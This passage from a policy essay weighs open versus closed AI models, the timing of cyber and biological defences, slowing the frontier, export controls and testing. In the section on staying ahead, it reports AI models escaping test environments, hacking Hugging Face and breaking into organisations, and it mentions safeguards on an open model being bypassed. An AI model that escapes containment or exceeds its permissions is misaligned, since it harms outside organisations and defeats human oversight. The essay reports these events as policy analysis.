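A faster frontier also leaves less warning before the closed model appears. Suppose testers can foresee a capability once the frontier is within 7 points of it. They get six months' notice if the frontier advances 14 points a year, but only four months if it advances 21. With the lag unchanged at six months, the total time to prepare falls from 12 months to 10. More new capabilities also arrive during that time, and Toner is pessimistic about a world that has to handle several new threats at once within a few years.

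### Defences that speed up with AI and defences that don't

Finding software flaws is the clearest case of a defence that improves as frontier models do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that with Mythos Preview's help, Firefox fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the gains to both better models and better techniques for directing them. If stronger models keep making this work faster, defenders could get more done in the same six months.

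Many other projects couldn't fix flaws as fast as AI found them. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, according to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. By 22 May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of them as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked for the reports to come more slowly. The count came less than seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so they may have fixed more since.

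Users then have to install the fixes. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies have good reason to install updates slowly, because a faulty update can crash their systems and many updates require downtime. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Better models may help test updates, but a hospital, for example, still has to decide when it can switch its systems off.

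Open models make this delay more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took less than two days to build each of its attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received. Attackers could already work backwards from a fix, but they used to need considerable time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. Anthropic reported a similar ability in Mythos Preview in June, less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

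The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research and about as much on Google Chrome, where they had no successful attack. They take no position on whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise keeping fixes private until users can install them, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but that may still be too slow.

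A lag of several months gives software makers time to reorganise how they release updates. But once an open model has the ability, every new fix starts another race that may last only days. An extra month of preparation therefore helps a company much more if it uses the time to make all its future updates faster than if it only clears a backlog.

Vaccines are harder still. In Anthropic's July statement on open models, Dario Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. AI could help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Neither today's lag of four to ten months nor the 16 months that followed GPT-4 would be long enough. Work on vaccines therefore has to begin before a closed model has the dangerous ability, and a faster frontier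 leaves less time for that work.

Some biological defences don't take as long. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton researchers, point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can start improving checks on synthetic DNA orders now, and better checks would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

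### The case for staying ahead

A company at the frontier can discover a danger before anyone else has a model capable of causing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One of them was stronger than any model OpenAI had released, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI learned of the problem before releasing that model, though it learned through a real attack on another company. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations.

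Anthropic argues that a lead also leaves more room for safety work. When competitors are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead. A counterargument is that a company that has to keep speeding up to preserve its lead has less time to study each model.

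Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could use the strongest AI to gain military superiority or repress its own people. He considers a model's openness irrelevant to this concern because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese military. The *2028* essay argues that if a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find ways into American infrastructure.

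Toner distinguishes between two kinds of target. Preventing an authoritarian state from taking the lead is a frontier target, because it depends on who has the best model. Speeding up the American frontier helps with this. Preventing criminals from getting a particular hacking ability is a fixed-capability target, because it depends on when that ability becomes public. A faster American frontier makes this harder to the extent that open models speed up too.

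Anthropic's proposed policies are mostly meant to slow followers, which would help with both. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. It estimates that these measures could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with "at least several months" in May. In its favourable scenario, China wouldn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competitors. It also builds frontier models, so its own research helps speed up the frontier, which may in turn speed up followers.

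### How much lag would offset a faster frontier?

Suppose the frontier speeds up from 14 to 21 points a year, starting from the familiar scores of 160 for closed models and 153 for open ones. Without the speed-up, open models would score 153 + 14t after t years. With it, the frontier's score one lag ago, and therefore the open score, is 160 + 21(t − L). Setting the two equal gives:

L = (1 + t) / 3

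This is the lag, in years, that would keep open models at the level they would have reached without the speed-up. It applies from month 6, when the speed-up first affects them. The lag has to be 8 months after one year, 12 after two and 16 after three, and keep growing by four months a year for as long as the frontier stays fast. If the frontier doubled its speed to 28 points a year, the lag would have to reach 15 months by year two and then grow by six months a year.

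The table compares this with other combinations. In the rows where the lag reaches 12 months, it grows by four months a year, starting in month 6.

| Frontier's speed, points a year | Lag after two years | Open score after two years | Closed models reach 174 | Open models reach 174 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 months | 181 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 21 | 6 months | 191.5 | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 months |
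| 21 | 12 months | 181 | Month 8 | Month 18 | 10 months |
| 14 | 12 months | 174 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 7 | 6 months | 170.5 | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |

Defenders benefit if the frontier speeds up and the lag grows enough to fully offset it. The public still gets a 174-point model in month 18, but defenders can work with a closed one for ten months before that instead of six. Defenders would benefit even more if the lag grew at the same rate without the speed-up, because the open model would not arrive until month 24.

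If the lag grew only to nine months by year two, it would not fully offset the speed-up. Open models would score about 186, still 5 points higher than without the speed-up. Defenders would have more time with each new closed model before open models matched it, but less time for projects they could start today.

Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month gap between America and China would offset this particular speed-up for two to five years. That gap closely resembles the one between closed and open models. Meeting the target would mean doubling or quadrupling a six-month lag, though the general lag has changed little since early 2025.

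These figures assume complete pass-through, which is the hardest case. Under the mixture of copying and independent research described earlier, the lag would rise to 7.5 months by year two without any new policy, and policy would have to add another 4.5 months. If open developers progressed entirely independently, the lag would reach 12 months without new policy, and racing would not make open models arrive any sooner.

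### Slowing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324, and the signers include Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

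The signers mainly worry that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can understand or control them. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said companies might have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

With a fixed lag, halving the frontier's speed would delay a 174-point open model by a year. The extra year would be very valuable for vaccines and other projects that can start now, but it wouldn't lengthen the window between a closed model's appearance and an open model matching it. If open developers kept advancing through their own research, that window would shrink. Slowing the frontier would also delay whatever good the stronger models could do.

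Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the statement is too mild. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes him as saying that the text plays down the chance of AI destroying civilisation, and that security measures would be futile against machines that improve themselves. Other critics see any international system for controlling AI development as a step towards tyranny. The most common practical objection is that cautious developers would slow down and let less cautious ones take the lead, which is why the signers want an international arrangement.

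Companies have been willing to stop training briefly on their own. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause it while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

### Lengthening the lag

Chip controls and action against distillation would slow followers without slowing the leaders. Keeping a dangerous closed model off the general market may also help. Toner supports modest delays of this kind, as long as nobody mistakes them for a permanent barrier.

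Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures can gain at most a few months. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step, but worry that to make restrictions work, a government would need to license models and control what researchers publish. They compare this with American restrictions on encryption software, which the government eventually relaxed and might have held back online banking and shopping. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could suddenly expose a country that relied on restrictions alone.

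Restrictions can hurt defenders too. Security researcher Joshua Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders had lost access to the best closed model just as attackers gained a nearly comparable open one. Uren made a similar argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). Limiting access to one American model does little once attackers can download one almost as good, although it may still matter for abilities that no open model has yet.

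Hugging Face faced the defenders' problem after it was attacked. Aspen Digital reports that when the company tried to investigate with closed models, their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Z.ai had released that model on 16 June, less than a month before the attack. With a longer lag, Hugging Face would have had to use an older, weaker open model.

### What people gain when open models arrive sooner

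The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the broader case for open models, which is that they let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without having to train their own, pay frontier prices for every task or depend on one supplier. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other organisations signed the first version on 24 July, four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Many of the signers would profit from wider use of open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips to run them.

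If a faster frontier brings an open model forward by four months, everybody gets these benefits four months sooner. That includes researchers, and AISI notes that some safety research is only possible with access to a model's weights.

Open models also reach defenders whom closed developers leave out. American companies limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations. ORF Middle East, a research centre, argues that in the near term open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence for most countries and businesses. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best models for every system they protect, while an attacker needs to examine only a few. A cheap open model would ease that problem, even if it were some months behind.

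The letter's signers concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that it is important for defenders to have comparable models because attackers use AI. Amodei agrees that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wants each model tested to settle the question.

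### Testing before release

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model won't behave as its developers intend). He says the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological attacks.

Since nobody can withdraw released weights, the timing of an evaluation matters more for an open model than for a closed one. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights became available to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated GLM-5.3 for two weeks before release, with vetted security partners taking part. Anthropic's later results suggest that attackers could still bypass the model's safeguards.

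A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. If every open model waited an extra month for tests, the delay would offset only the first three months of the faster frontier's effect on open models, since the necessary lag rises from six months to seven between months 6 and 9. Testing would help more by identifying the few models that need better safeguards or shouldn't be published at all.

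The industry letter warns against "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan object more to requiring government approval for every release than to voluntary tests, which they think could give defenders useful time if done well.

### Building resilience

The last option is to make attacks less harmful, regardless of when attackers gain the capability. Bernardi and colleagues divide this work into three stages. For example, a company can protect itself against emails that trick employees into giving away passwords by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise the messages, and limiting what an attacker could do with a stolen password. These measures don't depend on controlling who has which model, so they also protect against attacks that use stolen models or unexpected open releases.

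In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that defenders will waste the time they gain unless they get help using it. They compare this to Covid-19 in China. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the vaccines were less effective than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Access to a closed model could similarly fail to protect hospitals and water companies if they have nobody who can use it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations to help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools.

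Such work is under way on a small scale. A US government programme is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems. But the Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will take years, while AI itself is improving much faster. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over restrictions, admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to work together, and that the US government isn't good at this.
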